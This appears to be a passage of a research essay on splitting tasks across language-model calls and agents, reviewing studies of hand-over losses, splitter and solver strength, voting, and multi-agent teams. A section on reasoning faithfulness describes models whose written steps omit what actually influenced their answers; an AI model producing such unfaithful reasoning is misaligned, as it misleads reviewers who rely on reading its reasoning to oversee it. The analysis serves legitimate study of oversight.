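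The gap left after the repair changed more, falling from 24 points for gemma-3-12B to 4.5 for its successor. Every call includes the problem statement again, so this remaining loss must come from something about working in fixed stages other than missing information. Possible causes include mistakes in earlier calls and instructions to write only an expression, with no reasoning. Newer models seem to cope better with working in stages.

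I'd put less weight on the exact numbers, though.

 gemma-3-12B was an unusually bad case: over all 104 runs of this pipeline, the restored version trailed the single call by an average of 12 points. Gaps of 4 or 5 points are also close to the noise in a comparison of 200 problems. And gpt-oss-20B ran into its output limit in 16 of its 200 single calls, so its true gap may be several points larger. Even with the repair, the pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of the 104 runs.

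The cause of the tax may also change as models improve. In most of the older models, the tax depended mainly on what the earlier call wrote. In gemma-4-12B, the wording of the message accounted for about 1 point, while 14 points depended on whether the next call could reason step by step or had to output only expressions. Perhaps a stronger model can reconstruct what a poor message left out if it is allowed to reason, but this result comes from one model, and the other two new models did not both follow the same pattern.

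These experiments cover a narrow range. The largest model has 24 billion parameters and is far weaker than frontier models. The pipelines were written by hand, and each call saw only the latest message, whereas many real systems pass on more. The loss from hand-overs was smaller in all four comparisons on a simple task that used letters instead of mathematics. Above all, the better models could already solve most of the problems in a single call, so splitting had little to add. The study measures what is lost in hand-overs well, but it can't show whether splitting would gain more than it loses on problems that a single call can't solve.

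### When seeing less is an advantage

In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues split questions across model calls because a call that doesn't see the original question can't be misled by it. They wanted the reasoning to be faithful, meaning that the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. Anyone who checks a model's work by reading its reasoning needs this, because unfaithful steps may sound plausible even when the model reached its answer another way.

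One test of faithfulness was to plant a mistake in the reasoning and see whether the answer changed. A changed answer suggests that the model was relying on the reasoning. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned this suggestion in its reasoning, so any drop in accuracy showed an influence that the written steps left out.

| | Chain-of-thought | Subquestions in one call | Subquestions in separate calls |
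|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Separate calls gave the most faithful reasoning on both tests but the lowest accuracy. Cutting the reasoning short also affected their answers most. The methods showed no clear difference on a further test, in which the correct option in every worked example was "A".

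When the user suggests a wrong answer, separate calls become more accurate than chain-of-thought. Subtracting the losses in the table leaves separate calls with about 73% accuracy and chain-of-thought with about 65%. The solvers received only their subquestions, so they didn't get the user's suggestion unless the splitter included it.

A user might also accept the lower accuracy of separate calls to catch more errors. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that unfaithful reasoning can make people in law, medicine and finance overestimate how well they understand a model's decision. In the 2023 results, chain-of-thought left 14 wrong answers in a hundred and separate calls left 18. If faithful steps let a reviewer catch a quarter of those 18, and unfaithful steps hid all of the 14, splitting would leave 13.5 undetected errors per hundred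 answers instead of 14.

In the planted-mistake test, however, a model may change its answer either because it relies on the reasoning or because it isn't good enough to notice the mistake. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a similar problem with a related measure, which counts a model as unfaithful if it gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. After they corrected for models' preference for certain answer letters, this score closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74). A capable model can look unfaithful on such a measure because it doesn't need the steps.

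### Later tests of the trade

The loss of accuracy still appears in much stronger models. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, gave nine models 1,433 multi-hop questions with subquestions that people had checked. The models answered the subquestions either together in one call or in separate calls that didn't include the original question. Averaged over the six test sets, GPT-5.1 scored 3.9 points lower with separate calls and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.7 points lower, close to the 3.8-point loss in the 2023 study. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 0.3 points, and results for the six open models ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 3.4.

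Compared with asking the whole question directly, separate calls raised the open models' scores by 5 to 14 points on average but lowered the three frontier models' scores by 3 to 4. The fading hypothesis predicts this pattern. The baselines weren't equal, since GPT-5.1 used its built-in reasoning and most of the open models have none, so part of the open models' gain may come from writing out steps. But the ceiling effect can't explain the frontier models' losses, because GPT-5.1 answered only 53.9% of the hardest set correctly when asked directly, and separate calls lowered this by 7.8 points.

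Splitting a question can still help check a strong model's answer. Madhwal and colleagues asked each question both directly and through subquestions, and rejected the direct answer if the two disagreed. With separate calls, this method detected GPT-5.1's errors better than asking "Are you sure?" on five of the six test sets, using a score that balances missed errors against false alarms. The method used about six times as many tokens as a direct answer, and it can't catch an error that the model makes both ways.

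Later work has tested the faithfulness benefit less directly. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write an intermediate result, such as a grading checklist or a step-by-step trace of a program, and then an answer. They then edited the intermediate result and asked for the answer again, with the original input still visible. When predicting a program's output, Qwen3-235B gave an answer that matched its own trace 74% of the time but matched the edited trace only 17% of the time, apparently because it could work out the answer from the program and ignore the trace. When adding up a grading checklist, it followed 83% of the edits, compared with 26% for Qwen3-1.7B.

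This suggests that restoring the original problem, which worked for Bu and colleagues, may reduce the faithfulness that separate calls provide. A call that sees the problem can correct an earlier call's mistake, but it can also ignore the earlier work, and a reviewer who reads that work would then learn little about the answer. Neither study measured how restoring the problem changes both accuracy and faithfulness, so the size of this effect is unknown.

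Radhakrishnan and colleagues hoped that training would remove the trade-off. The evidence so far is mixed. Somov and colleagues found that training models to follow edited results made them much more likely to do so. But *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that rewarding correctness and faithfulness equally can leave a model worse at both than before training.

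It is also unclear how much splitting a task would improve the faithfulness of today's reasoning models. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of the cases where they had influenced its answer, while an earlier study put the figure at 39%. The studies used different hints and different standards for what counted as an acknowledgement, so comparing their figures with the 2023 results would be of little use.

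### Gains where a single call does badly

Splitting a task can be worthwhile even for a recent model when the hand-over between steps keeps nearly all the information. *Transcribe, Then Reason* (Li and Shi, 2026) compares two ways of having Gemini 3.1 Pro write thorough reviews of long recordings and of papers supplied as page images. The model either worked directly from the audio or images in a single call, or transcribed the source in one pass and wrote the review from the transcript alone in a second. GPT-5.4 extracted about 50 facts from each source and counted how many the review covered.

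Over 21 tests, average coverage rose from 65% to 77%, and the number of unsupported claims fell in 18 of them. The model's own transcripts contained 361 of the 362 facts that its single-call reviews left out, so it had been able to hear or read the missing material. Letting it reason longer in a single call didn't help much. For one lecture, coverage rose from 77% to 81% with the largest reasoning budget but reached 98% with two passes. When asked for a transcript and a review in one reply, the model often wrote a poorer review or ran out of space before starting it.

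The gain tended to be larger where the single call covered fewer facts (a correlation of −0.45). Some of this must be a ceiling effect, so the share of missed facts that the second pass recovered is a fairer measure.

| Recording | Single call | Two passes | Gain in points | Share of missed facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard moot court | 36% | 86% | 50 | 78% |
| Stanford biology lecture | 59% | 94% | 35 | 85% |
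| Talk on GPT models | 63% | 96% | 33 | 89% |
| MIT lecture | 77% | 98% | 21 | 91% |
| Video on transformers | 88% | 96% | 8 | 67% |

The gains range from 8 to 50 points, but the share recovered varies much less and doesn't fall steadily as the baseline improves. The same is true of eight of the nine recordings that the model reviewed, where the share was between 67% and 91%. For recordings, the ceiling effect explains most of the pattern, because two passes removed roughly the same proportion of omissions and a weak baseline had more of them. Noise in the single-call scores also contributes.

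Room for improvement did not guarantee a gain. The average gain for papers was close to zero, compared with 22 points for the recordings, and one paper's coverage fell from 50% to 40% with two passes. Long papers produce long transcripts, which did not fit in a single review. Reviewing one 104-page paper in sections raised its coverage from 78% to 94%.

Without the source, Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. Its unsupported claims on that same paper rose from 4 to 20, often because it filled in details of cited works from memory. Giving Gemini the original source along with the transcript didn't consistently improve coverage, unlike the repair in the mathematics pipelines. The transcripts already contained almost every fact, so the source had little to add.

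A weak baseline also doesn't imply a weak model. On all five recordings that Li and Shi tested with both models, the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash covered more facts in a single call than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Two passes added an average of only 2.5 points for Flash, compared with 22 for Pro. Flash often had little left to gain, but on the moot court recording it had room to improve and still rose only from 60% to 62%, while Pro rose from 36% to 86%. On that recording, the stronger model made far better use of the transcript, as the growth hypothesis would predict.

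## Whether the splitter or the solver has to be strong

A stronger base model may gain more from decomposition because it divides tasks better or because it solves the parts better. Most experiments use one model for both jobs, so their results can't separate these two explanations. A few use a different model for each job and change one model at a time.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the solver should usually matter more, because it runs on every step while the splitter runs only once. Suppose the splitter writes a workable plan 80% of the time, the plan has four steps, and the solver gets each step right 80% of the time. Ignoring hand-over losses, the system succeeds 0.8 × 0.8⁴ = 33% of the time. Improving the splitter to 90% raises this to 37%, while improving the solver to 90% raises it to 52%. Voting can remove many solver errors, but it can't fix a bad plan, so with the original splitter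 the system would succeed only 80% of the time even if the solver were perfect.

### Changing one role at a time

Liu and colleagues tested all nine splitter and solver pairings of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on hard competition mathematics. The splitter listed the subtasks and their dependencies, and the solver worked through the list. Accuracy rose with the size of either model, but much more steeply with the size of the solver. Enlarging the solver alone raised accuracy almost as much as enlarging both.

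The design favoured the solver, however. Every solver call received the original problem along with its subtask, so a strong solver could correct or ignore a poor plan. A better splitter also couldn't add much, because plans of this kind didn't help on these problems. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with them and 50.1% with plain chain-of-thought.

Reasoning models always did better than ordinary ones as solvers, but had mixed effects as splitters. At 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, they wrote far fewer invalid plans than the ordinary models, but at 14 billion they wrote more. A plan counted as invalid if it broke the required format, so these counts are weak evidence of whether the plans were sensible. The reversal may be partly because the ordinary models at the two smaller sizes were mathematics specialists, while the 14B one was a general model.

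An older experiment, *Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), found that a small model learns splitting more easily than solving. One model wrote up to three subquestions, and another answered them and then the main question. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the system got 65.1% of school arithmetic problems right. Using the much weaker Vicuna-13B as the splitter lowered this only to 62.9%, but using it as the solver lowered it to 28.1%. After the researchers trained Vicuna on GPT-3.5's output, the system reached 67.0% with Vicuna as the splitter, slightly higher than with GPT-3.5 in both roles, but only 49.0% with Vicuna as the solver.

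The trained splitter also handled unfamiliar material better than a trained solver. After both were trained on questions about the same text passages, the splitter scored 63.2% on arithmetic and the solver scored 11.3%. Wu and colleagues suggest that solving requires a lot of stored knowledge, while splitting mostly requires general habits, which fit into a small model.

They also paired the splitters with three solvers of different strengths. The table compares Vicuna before and after it was trained as a splitter, this time on examples that had led to correct answers.

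| Solver | Arithmetic, untrained splitter | Arithmetic, trained splitter | Passages, untrained splitter | Passages, trained splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 29.5 | 31.5 | 26.6 | 33.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.0 | 66.5 | 47.3 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 79.4 | 81.0 |

On both tests the better splitter helped GPT-3.5, the middle solver, most, by 9.5 and 14.6 points. Vicuna often couldn't answer even good subquestions, while GPT-4 did well even with poor ones. The ceiling effect accounts for GPT-4's smaller gain on arithmetic, since the better splitter removed about a quarter of the errors for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On passages, GPT-4 had less use for a good splitter, which recovered only 8% of the score it had missed, compared with 28% for GPT-3.5.

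In *Route-and-Reason*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B splitter while Llama 3 8B solved all the subtasks. Accuracy rose from 28% to 34% on competition mathematics, from 38% to 45% on navigation commands and from 6% to 10% on a programming test. When the trained splitter's subtasks could go to a range of models up to GPT-4o, accuracy was 76.5%, 62% and 38%, respectively. The two sets of scores come from different samples of 100 and 200 tasks, but better solvers clearly raised accuracy more here than a better splitter did.

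In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on office tasks (banking, messaging, travel and calendar), where a weak planner lowered success more than a weak executor did. The planner in such a system can look at the result of each action and revise the plan, so it makes many decisions rather than one, and the arithmetic above is no longer a reason to prioritise the solver. The best model for one role may also not be the best for the other. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested three models on web tasks, and pairs of different models generally did better than one model in both roles.

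### A program in place of the splitter

*Decompose, Don't Expand* goes further and gives most of the work to an ordinary program. Its nine models had to edit 3D scenes. Given a request such as "make Maya twice as big", the system has to work out which part of the scene the user means, which operation to apply and what value to use.

At first the model did all of this itself, with the names of the parts and the list of operations in its prompt. Then a host program took over what fixed rules could decide. It identified the part and the operation from the request's wording, and split requests for several operations when the division was clear. The model still supplied the values, resolved ambiguous cases and named parts that had no label. The table shows scores before and after the change for three of the models.

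| | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 14B | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right parts | 5% → 91% | 45% → 91% | 68% → 91% |
| Choosing the operation | 9% → 86% | 95% → 86% | 100% → 86% |
| Requests for several operations | 0% → 85% | 62% → 85% | 85% → 85% |
| Extracting values | 68% → 86% | 95% → 91% | 95% → 91% |
| Naming unlabelled parts | 67% → 67% | 89% → 89% | 100% → 100% |
| Overall | 27% → 85% | 77% → 89% | 89% → 90% |

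The overall gain was 58 points for the smallest model, 12 for the 14B model and 1 for Fable. The ceiling effect can't explain all of this decline, because the program removed about four fifths of the smallest model's errors, half of the 14B model's and less than a tenth of Fable's. The program made the six strongest models worse at choosing operations. They had scored at least 95% by themselves, but every model scored 86% with the program because that was how often the program chose correctly.

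Much of the smallest model's trouble had been with the form of its output, which contained no readable operation in 51 of 88 test cases. This never happened once the model only had to fill in what the program had left open, and its average output fell from 1,385 tokens to 26. The numbers are rough because each task had only 9 to 22 test cases (a drop from 100% to 86% amounts to three cases) and most of the Claude results come from single runs.

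The paper's subtitle describes its systems as "capability-independent". This is true by definition for the work the program does, since nine models will get the same score on a task that none of them performs. The ability to do that work came from the people who named the parts of the scene, drew up a closed list of operations and wrote the program. *Decompose, Don't Expand* acknowledges this, describing the training cost it saves as shifted elsewhere rather than eliminated.

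The two tasks still left to the models are a better test of whether strength matters. In extracting values, the smallest model scored 86% and the others between 91% and 95%, so asking a narrow question brought a very weak model close to the strongest. Naming unlabelled parts still depended on strength, with scores from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable. A person had already done this task by hand for the rest of the system. If the smallest model had to name the parts and a request involved two of them, both names would be right only about 45% of the time (0.67², if the errors are independent). Otherwise, the program would look up the wrong part even if its code were correct.

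### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how much weak solvers can do when people split the task for them. The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models asked to write out the whole solution rarely got beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

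The researchers made a separate call for each move to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The system discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because confused replies tended to have both problems. It repeated each step until one answer led every other by three votes, and all 1,048,575 moves were correct.

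If a model gets a step right with probability p, and its wrong answers all agree with each other, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Any p above 0.5 is therefore enough in principle, because a larger lead can bring the chance of success as close to 1 as necessary. In practice, the cost depends heavily on p. The table applies the paper's formulas to a 95% chance of completing all the moves.

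| Accuracy of one call (p) | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 421 | about 21,000 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.999 | 3 | 3 |

GPT-4.1 mini made about one error in a thousand calls, so three votes were usually enough, and a stronger model would have barely improved accuracy. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that the more expensive reasoning models would have cost more in total even if they had never made a mistake.

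The solvers had a good deal of help. Their prompt contained the whole strategy: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move of another disk. A program of a few lines can follow these rules, but the researchers wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can think of one. The hand-overs were also close to ideal, since the position and the last move contain everything the next call needs. Few real tasks can be summarized so briefly and completely.

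### Steps that every vote gets wrong

The formula also assumes that all steps are about equally hard. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same kind of single-step calls and voting to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which equal numbers of red and blue pieces on a line have to change places. The solvers again received the strategy. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces of each colour. Its success rate fell to 16% with 12 of each and to zero with 13, although that version takes only 195 moves.

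Nearly all the steps were easy, but on a few, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. It tended to choose the right move but miscopy the new position, omitting one piece from a long row of identical ones. More votes can't correct such an error. In the Towers of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini's error rate stayed below about 8% at every step with up to 12 disks. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help too. If so, a better description of the task could substitute for a stronger solver.

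Their own remedy was to split the task less finely. When the votes on a step disagreed, each new call predicted eight moves ahead, and the system combined predictions from different starting positions. When o4-mini got a step wrong at the start of a sequence, it often got the same step right later in another sequence. The success rate with 13 pieces of each colour rose from zero to 76%, but the system used nearly five times as many tokens.

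Which steps were hard varied between models, so a solver that is stronger on average may still fail where a weaker one succeeds. GPT-5.2 could handle larger puzzles than o4-mini, and on the largest puzzles it did better when it chose how many moves to make in each call than when it made one move per call. This fits the earlier theory that stronger models do best with fewer, larger steps.

### Known splits and splits that someone has to find

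The question about twenty supplier contracts is easy to divide. The rules for the Towers of Hanoi take more thought, but a person has to write them only once to use them for a million moves. On tasks like these, weak solvers can do well as long as they can handle every step. It also makes sense to have a strong model or a skilled person design the split, because the same design can be used many times. *SCOPE* did this by having a strong model write each policy program once. GPT-5 directing calls to GPT-5-mini is similar, except that GPT-5 has to make a new plan for each input.

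Other tasks have no obvious split. To divide the proof of a new theorem, a mathematician has to guess which intermediate results would be enough to prove the theorem, and that guess may be most of the work.

Vicuna became a good splitter by training to imitate GPT-3.5, which could already divide such questions, so its success doesn't show that small models can do this work on their own. Before training, it wrote poor subquestions. Given a report of a football game and asked how many field goals both teams had kicked in the first half, it produced a first subquestion about which teams had played. Wu and colleagues think that splitting is easy to learn from a teacher but hard to acquire without one, and compare this to the difference between learning a theorem of physics and discovering it.

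Models can find some splits themselves. When asked for a strategy for the Towers of Hanoi, they most often propose the one that Meyerson and colleagues put in their prompt. The team had GPT-4.1 mini divide multiplication problems into smaller ones, vote on the divisions, solve the parts and combine the answers. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of those with six digits, more than it managed in a single call. But schools teach this way of splitting multiplication, so the model had probably seen it many times in training.

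Models do less well when the best approach depends on the task. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), models chose between four ways of planning, such as fixing all the steps in advance or searching through alternatives. They didn't reliably choose the best one, and worked examples led to better choices only for some models on some tests. GPT-5.2 also often needed hints to split long reasoning problems well.

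Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide into small enough steps, or that would take too much computation to divide. The experiments that swapped splitters and solvers can't settle this, because most of their tasks had a familiar split. Where the split is hard to find, a stronger splitter may well help more than a stronger solver.

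## Comparisons of single agents with teams that divide the work

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a search or editing a file, and uses the result to choose the next one. A single agent may make dozens of model calls, but each call includes what came before, so for long jobs a single agent is the closest equivalent of a single call. Multi-agent systems come in two kinds. In some, the agents split the job, so that one reads a company's filings while another goes through the news. In others, every agent attempts the whole job, and the agents then vote or debate. Only comparisons with the first kind test decomposition, but many studies report both kinds together.

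### A gain that shrank between two models

*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* by Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) is the usual source for the claim that teams lose their advantage as models improve. It compares three results that earlier papers reported for teams built on OpenAI's ChatGPT with its own runs using Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last two columns of the table show the gains as shares of errors removed.

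| | ChatGPT, single → team | Gemini 2.0 Flash, single → team | Errors removed, ChatGPT | Errors removed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.0% → 87.7% | 90.2% → 93.2% | 63% | 31% |
| MBPP (programming) | 52.2% → 68.2% | 79.6% → 80.8% | 33% | 6% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 77% → 85% | 93.8% → 94.6% | 35% | 13% |

The gains fell from about 21, 16 and 8 points to 3 or less. The ceiling effect accounts for some of this drop, but the share of errors removed also fell by at least half on every test.

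Still, I'd be careful with this table. The arithmetic row tests debate, which doesn't divide the work. The ChatGPT figures come from other groups, and Gao and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original benefit of self-collaboration, the team in the MBPP row. They rewrote its prompts and cut it from three agents to two. The HumanEval row is labeled MetaGPT, a different team whose agents play roles such as architect and engineer, but the row's Gemini scores match the appendix's results for self-collaboration, so it may compare two different teams as well as two different models. When Gao and colleagues ran MetaGPT itself with GPT-4o, it lowered the HumanEval score from 93% to 79%.

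### The same team with six models

The appendix contains a better test. In the two-agent version of self-collaboration, an analyst writes a plan and a coder writes the program. Gao and colleagues ran it with six models and counted how many problems the single agent and the team each solved. These percentages are calculated from their counts.

| | HumanEval | DS-1000 | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
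| Llama 3 8B | 65% → 63% | 14% → 25% | 35% → 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% → 74% | 33% → 45% | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 82% → 77% | 25% → 48% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83% → 84% | 26% → 36% | 39% → 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90% → 93% | 63% → 62% | 47% → 46% |
| GPT-4o | 93% → 91% | 50% → 47% | 50% → 48% |

The results on DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data science problems, fit the fading hypothesis well. The team helped the four weaker models by 9 to 23 points and slightly hurt the two stronger ones, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. The ceiling effect can't explain this, because those two models left 37% and 50% of the problems unsolved when they worked alone.

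On BigCodeBench, another programming test, the team instead lowered scores, by 7 and 11 points for the two weaker models but only 1 and 3 points for the stronger ones. On both tests, the team's effect, whether good or bad, was closer to zero with stronger models. One possible reason is that a strong coder doesn't rely much on the analyst. When Gao and colleagues cut the analyst's message short, only about the first quarter of it affected accuracy, and coders based on more advanced models did well without any plan.

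The HumanEval results add little evidence, because only GPT-3.5 gained much from working in a team, and its single-agent scores look unreliable. As a single agent, it solved 40% of HumanEval but 95% of MBPP, and it scored higher on MBPP than GPT-4o or either Gemini model.

Gao and colleagues name one exception to the decline, the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. Using a team raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 25.0% to 38.3%, and even the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 53 to 55 problems out of 60. But the three solvers in each team debated, and each attempted the whole problem. The Gemini 2.0 Flash team read 220 times as many tokens as the single agent and wrote 11 times as many. A vote among several independent answers might have done as well, so the exception provides little evidence about whether splitting tasks helps.

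### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) reports a much broader comparison. Its 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, with eight or nine models on each. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and merges the results. A hybrid team adds messages between the workers. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. In an independent team, they work separately and a last step only joins their outputs. The centralised team is the clearest test of decomposition, so the table gives its scores, averaged over the models and ordered by how well a single agent did.

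| | Single agent | Centralised team | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.1 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −6.6 |
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −1.6 |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −28.6 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −0.8 |

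In the study, the teams' scores ranged from 80.8% above the single agent's to 70.0% below it. The centralised team had the largest gain, on Finance Agent, where it scored 28 points higher than the single agent and made 43% fewer errors. The independent team had the largest loss, on PlanCraft, where the centralised team also did worse than the single agent, by 50.3%.

The transcripts suggest why the results on the two tasks differed so much. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall in three turns. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary. On Finance Agent, a single agent searched one source after another and didn't examine any of them in depth. The team could examine news, filings and operations at the same time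 because none of these parts depended on the others.

Stronger models also seemed to work best in smaller teams. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's debating team peaked with fewer and its centralised team gained little beyond five. This agrees with the theory that a stronger model does best with fewer steps, but the comparison covers only two models.

### Where the 45% threshold comes from

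Kim and colleagues are best known for a rule of thumb: adding agents stops paying once a single agent gets more than about 45% of the tasks right. The rule comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 configurations that predicts a system's score from 19 terms. Three of those terms matter here. Let P be the single agent's accuracy and A the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The predicted score then includes

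0.250 × P + 0.040 × A − 0.236 × P × A

More agents raise the prediction only if 0.040 − 0.236 × P is positive, so P must be below about 0.17 (0.040 / 0.236). Kim and colleagues convert this threshold to a raw accuracy of about 45%.

The formula doesn't fit very well. It explains a bit over a third of the variation in scores on configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373, or 0.413 with a different measure of model ability). A simpler formula that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the other terms, including the one that produces the threshold, add very little predictive power.

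The threshold is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the −0.236 coefficient were exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average single-agent score to 0.66 above it. The −0.236 coefficient is no longer statistically significant after accounting for the fact that the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks.

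The term that held up best was the coefficient of 0.250 on P, the single-agent score. Kim and colleagues cite it as confirmation that gains run out as single agents get better, but I don't think it confirms that. A positive coefficient means that systems score higher where a single agent scores higher, not that the gain shrinks. The same pattern would appear if some tasks were simply easier than others.

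The benchmark averages also support the rule only weakly. On benchmarks where a single agent scored below 45%, the centralised team's gains were 0, −7 and +28 points. Where it scored above 45%, they were −2, −29 and −1. Without Finance Agent and PlanCraft, the averages would show almost no threshold. Single agents scored nearly the same on Terminal-Bench and Finance Agent, but the team's gains on the two differed by 35 points. Whether a task divides into independent parts mattered far more than how well a single agent did on it.

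On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule correctly predicted whether the single agent or the team would do better for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark. But each pair had only 20 tasks, which leaves an uncertainty of about 20 points either way, and the single agent was compared with the best of the four teams. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, simulated tests of this size in which the gain fell by 3 points for every 10-point increase in single-agent accuracy. Only 4% of the simulations produced 15 correct predictions out of 16, so the rule's score was lucky even if the rule is true.

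There is also little reason to expect the same threshold everywhere. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes a simple model of debate in which each round turns a share a of the wrong agents right and a share b of the right agents wrong. If a share p of the agents are right beforehand, the change in accuracy is

(1 − p) × a − p × b

so debate does harm when p is above a / (a + b). If a round corrects 20% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones, the threshold is 67%. With those two numbers swapped, it is 33%. If a reliable checker, such as a set of software tests, blocks nearly all harmful changes, the threshold approaches 100%. The model describes debate, but a team that divides its work probably has a similar dependence on how well it catches its own mistakes.

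### Unequal computation and scattered facts

Kim and colleagues set the same limit on total iterations for single agents and teams, but the centralised teams still took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for the single agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine studies used only a small part of Kim and colleagues' data: 18 comparisons between single agents and centralised teams on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In these comparisons, the teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than the single agents.

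On SWE-bench Verified alone, teams averaged 1.7 percentage points below single agents, but slightly above them in log-odds. The log-odds lead comes from one small model, GPT-5-nano, which scored 5% as a single agent and 35% as a team, and log-odds give heavy weight to gains from such a low score. The fading hypothesis predicts a large gain for a weak model, but with 20 tasks this one amounts to six extra solved problems.

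The result can also depend on the size of the budget that both sides get. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams equal numbers of thinking tokens on multi-hop questions. In the two designs that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analysed, debate and step-by-step refinement, the multi-agent systems were 7.7 points ahead with 100 tokens, about 1 point behind with 500, and 2 to 3.5 points behind with 1,000 to 10,000. The 100-token limit cut off both sides' reasoning, so the lead there is weak evidence about normal use. Neither design splits the task, but the multi-agent systems were also behind, by 1.7 points on average, across all five designs in the study, including one with parallel subtasks.

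Differences in tools also confound these comparisons. On one benchmark in the audit, GPT-5 scored 48.5% with a single chain-of-thought and 57.0% with a vote among five. Automatically designed teams scored between 20% and 63%. A team designed by human experts scored 96.5%, but it had tools made for that kind of task, and a single agent with the same tools might have done nearly as well.

In another experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, a team did badly when its members had to share facts. Five agents chose among four candidates. All of them saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate, while six facts that favoured the right one were spread among them, two to an agent. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 92.5% of the time when a single call contained all the facts, but only 18.2% of the time when five agents discussed the question, which is worse than guessing. The agents mentioned all of their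 private facts in only 6% of the cases.

A stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, did even worse on a smaller set of 50 questions. It got every question right when it saw all the facts, but none right as a team. About 94% of what it wrote was reasoning that the other agents never saw. The task is artificial and designed to be hard for groups, but the hand-over loss clearly persisted with a better model. A developer could probably fix much of this loss by instructing each agent to list every fact it has.

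### A test in customer service

Kim and colleagues' benchmarks involve no users. In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with GPT-5.2 playing the customers. The single agent talked to the customer and used the company's tools itself. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent read and changed the database, and a third advised on company policy. Each model was tested on 50 tasks per company, each run three times. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent used in a conversation at the 75th percentile of length.

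| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 42.7% → 45.3% | 68.0% → 44.7% | 32.7% → 19.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.7% → 58.0% | 76.0% → 48.0% | 77.3% → 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.7% → 62.7% | 77.3% → 41.3% | 34.0% → 12.0% |
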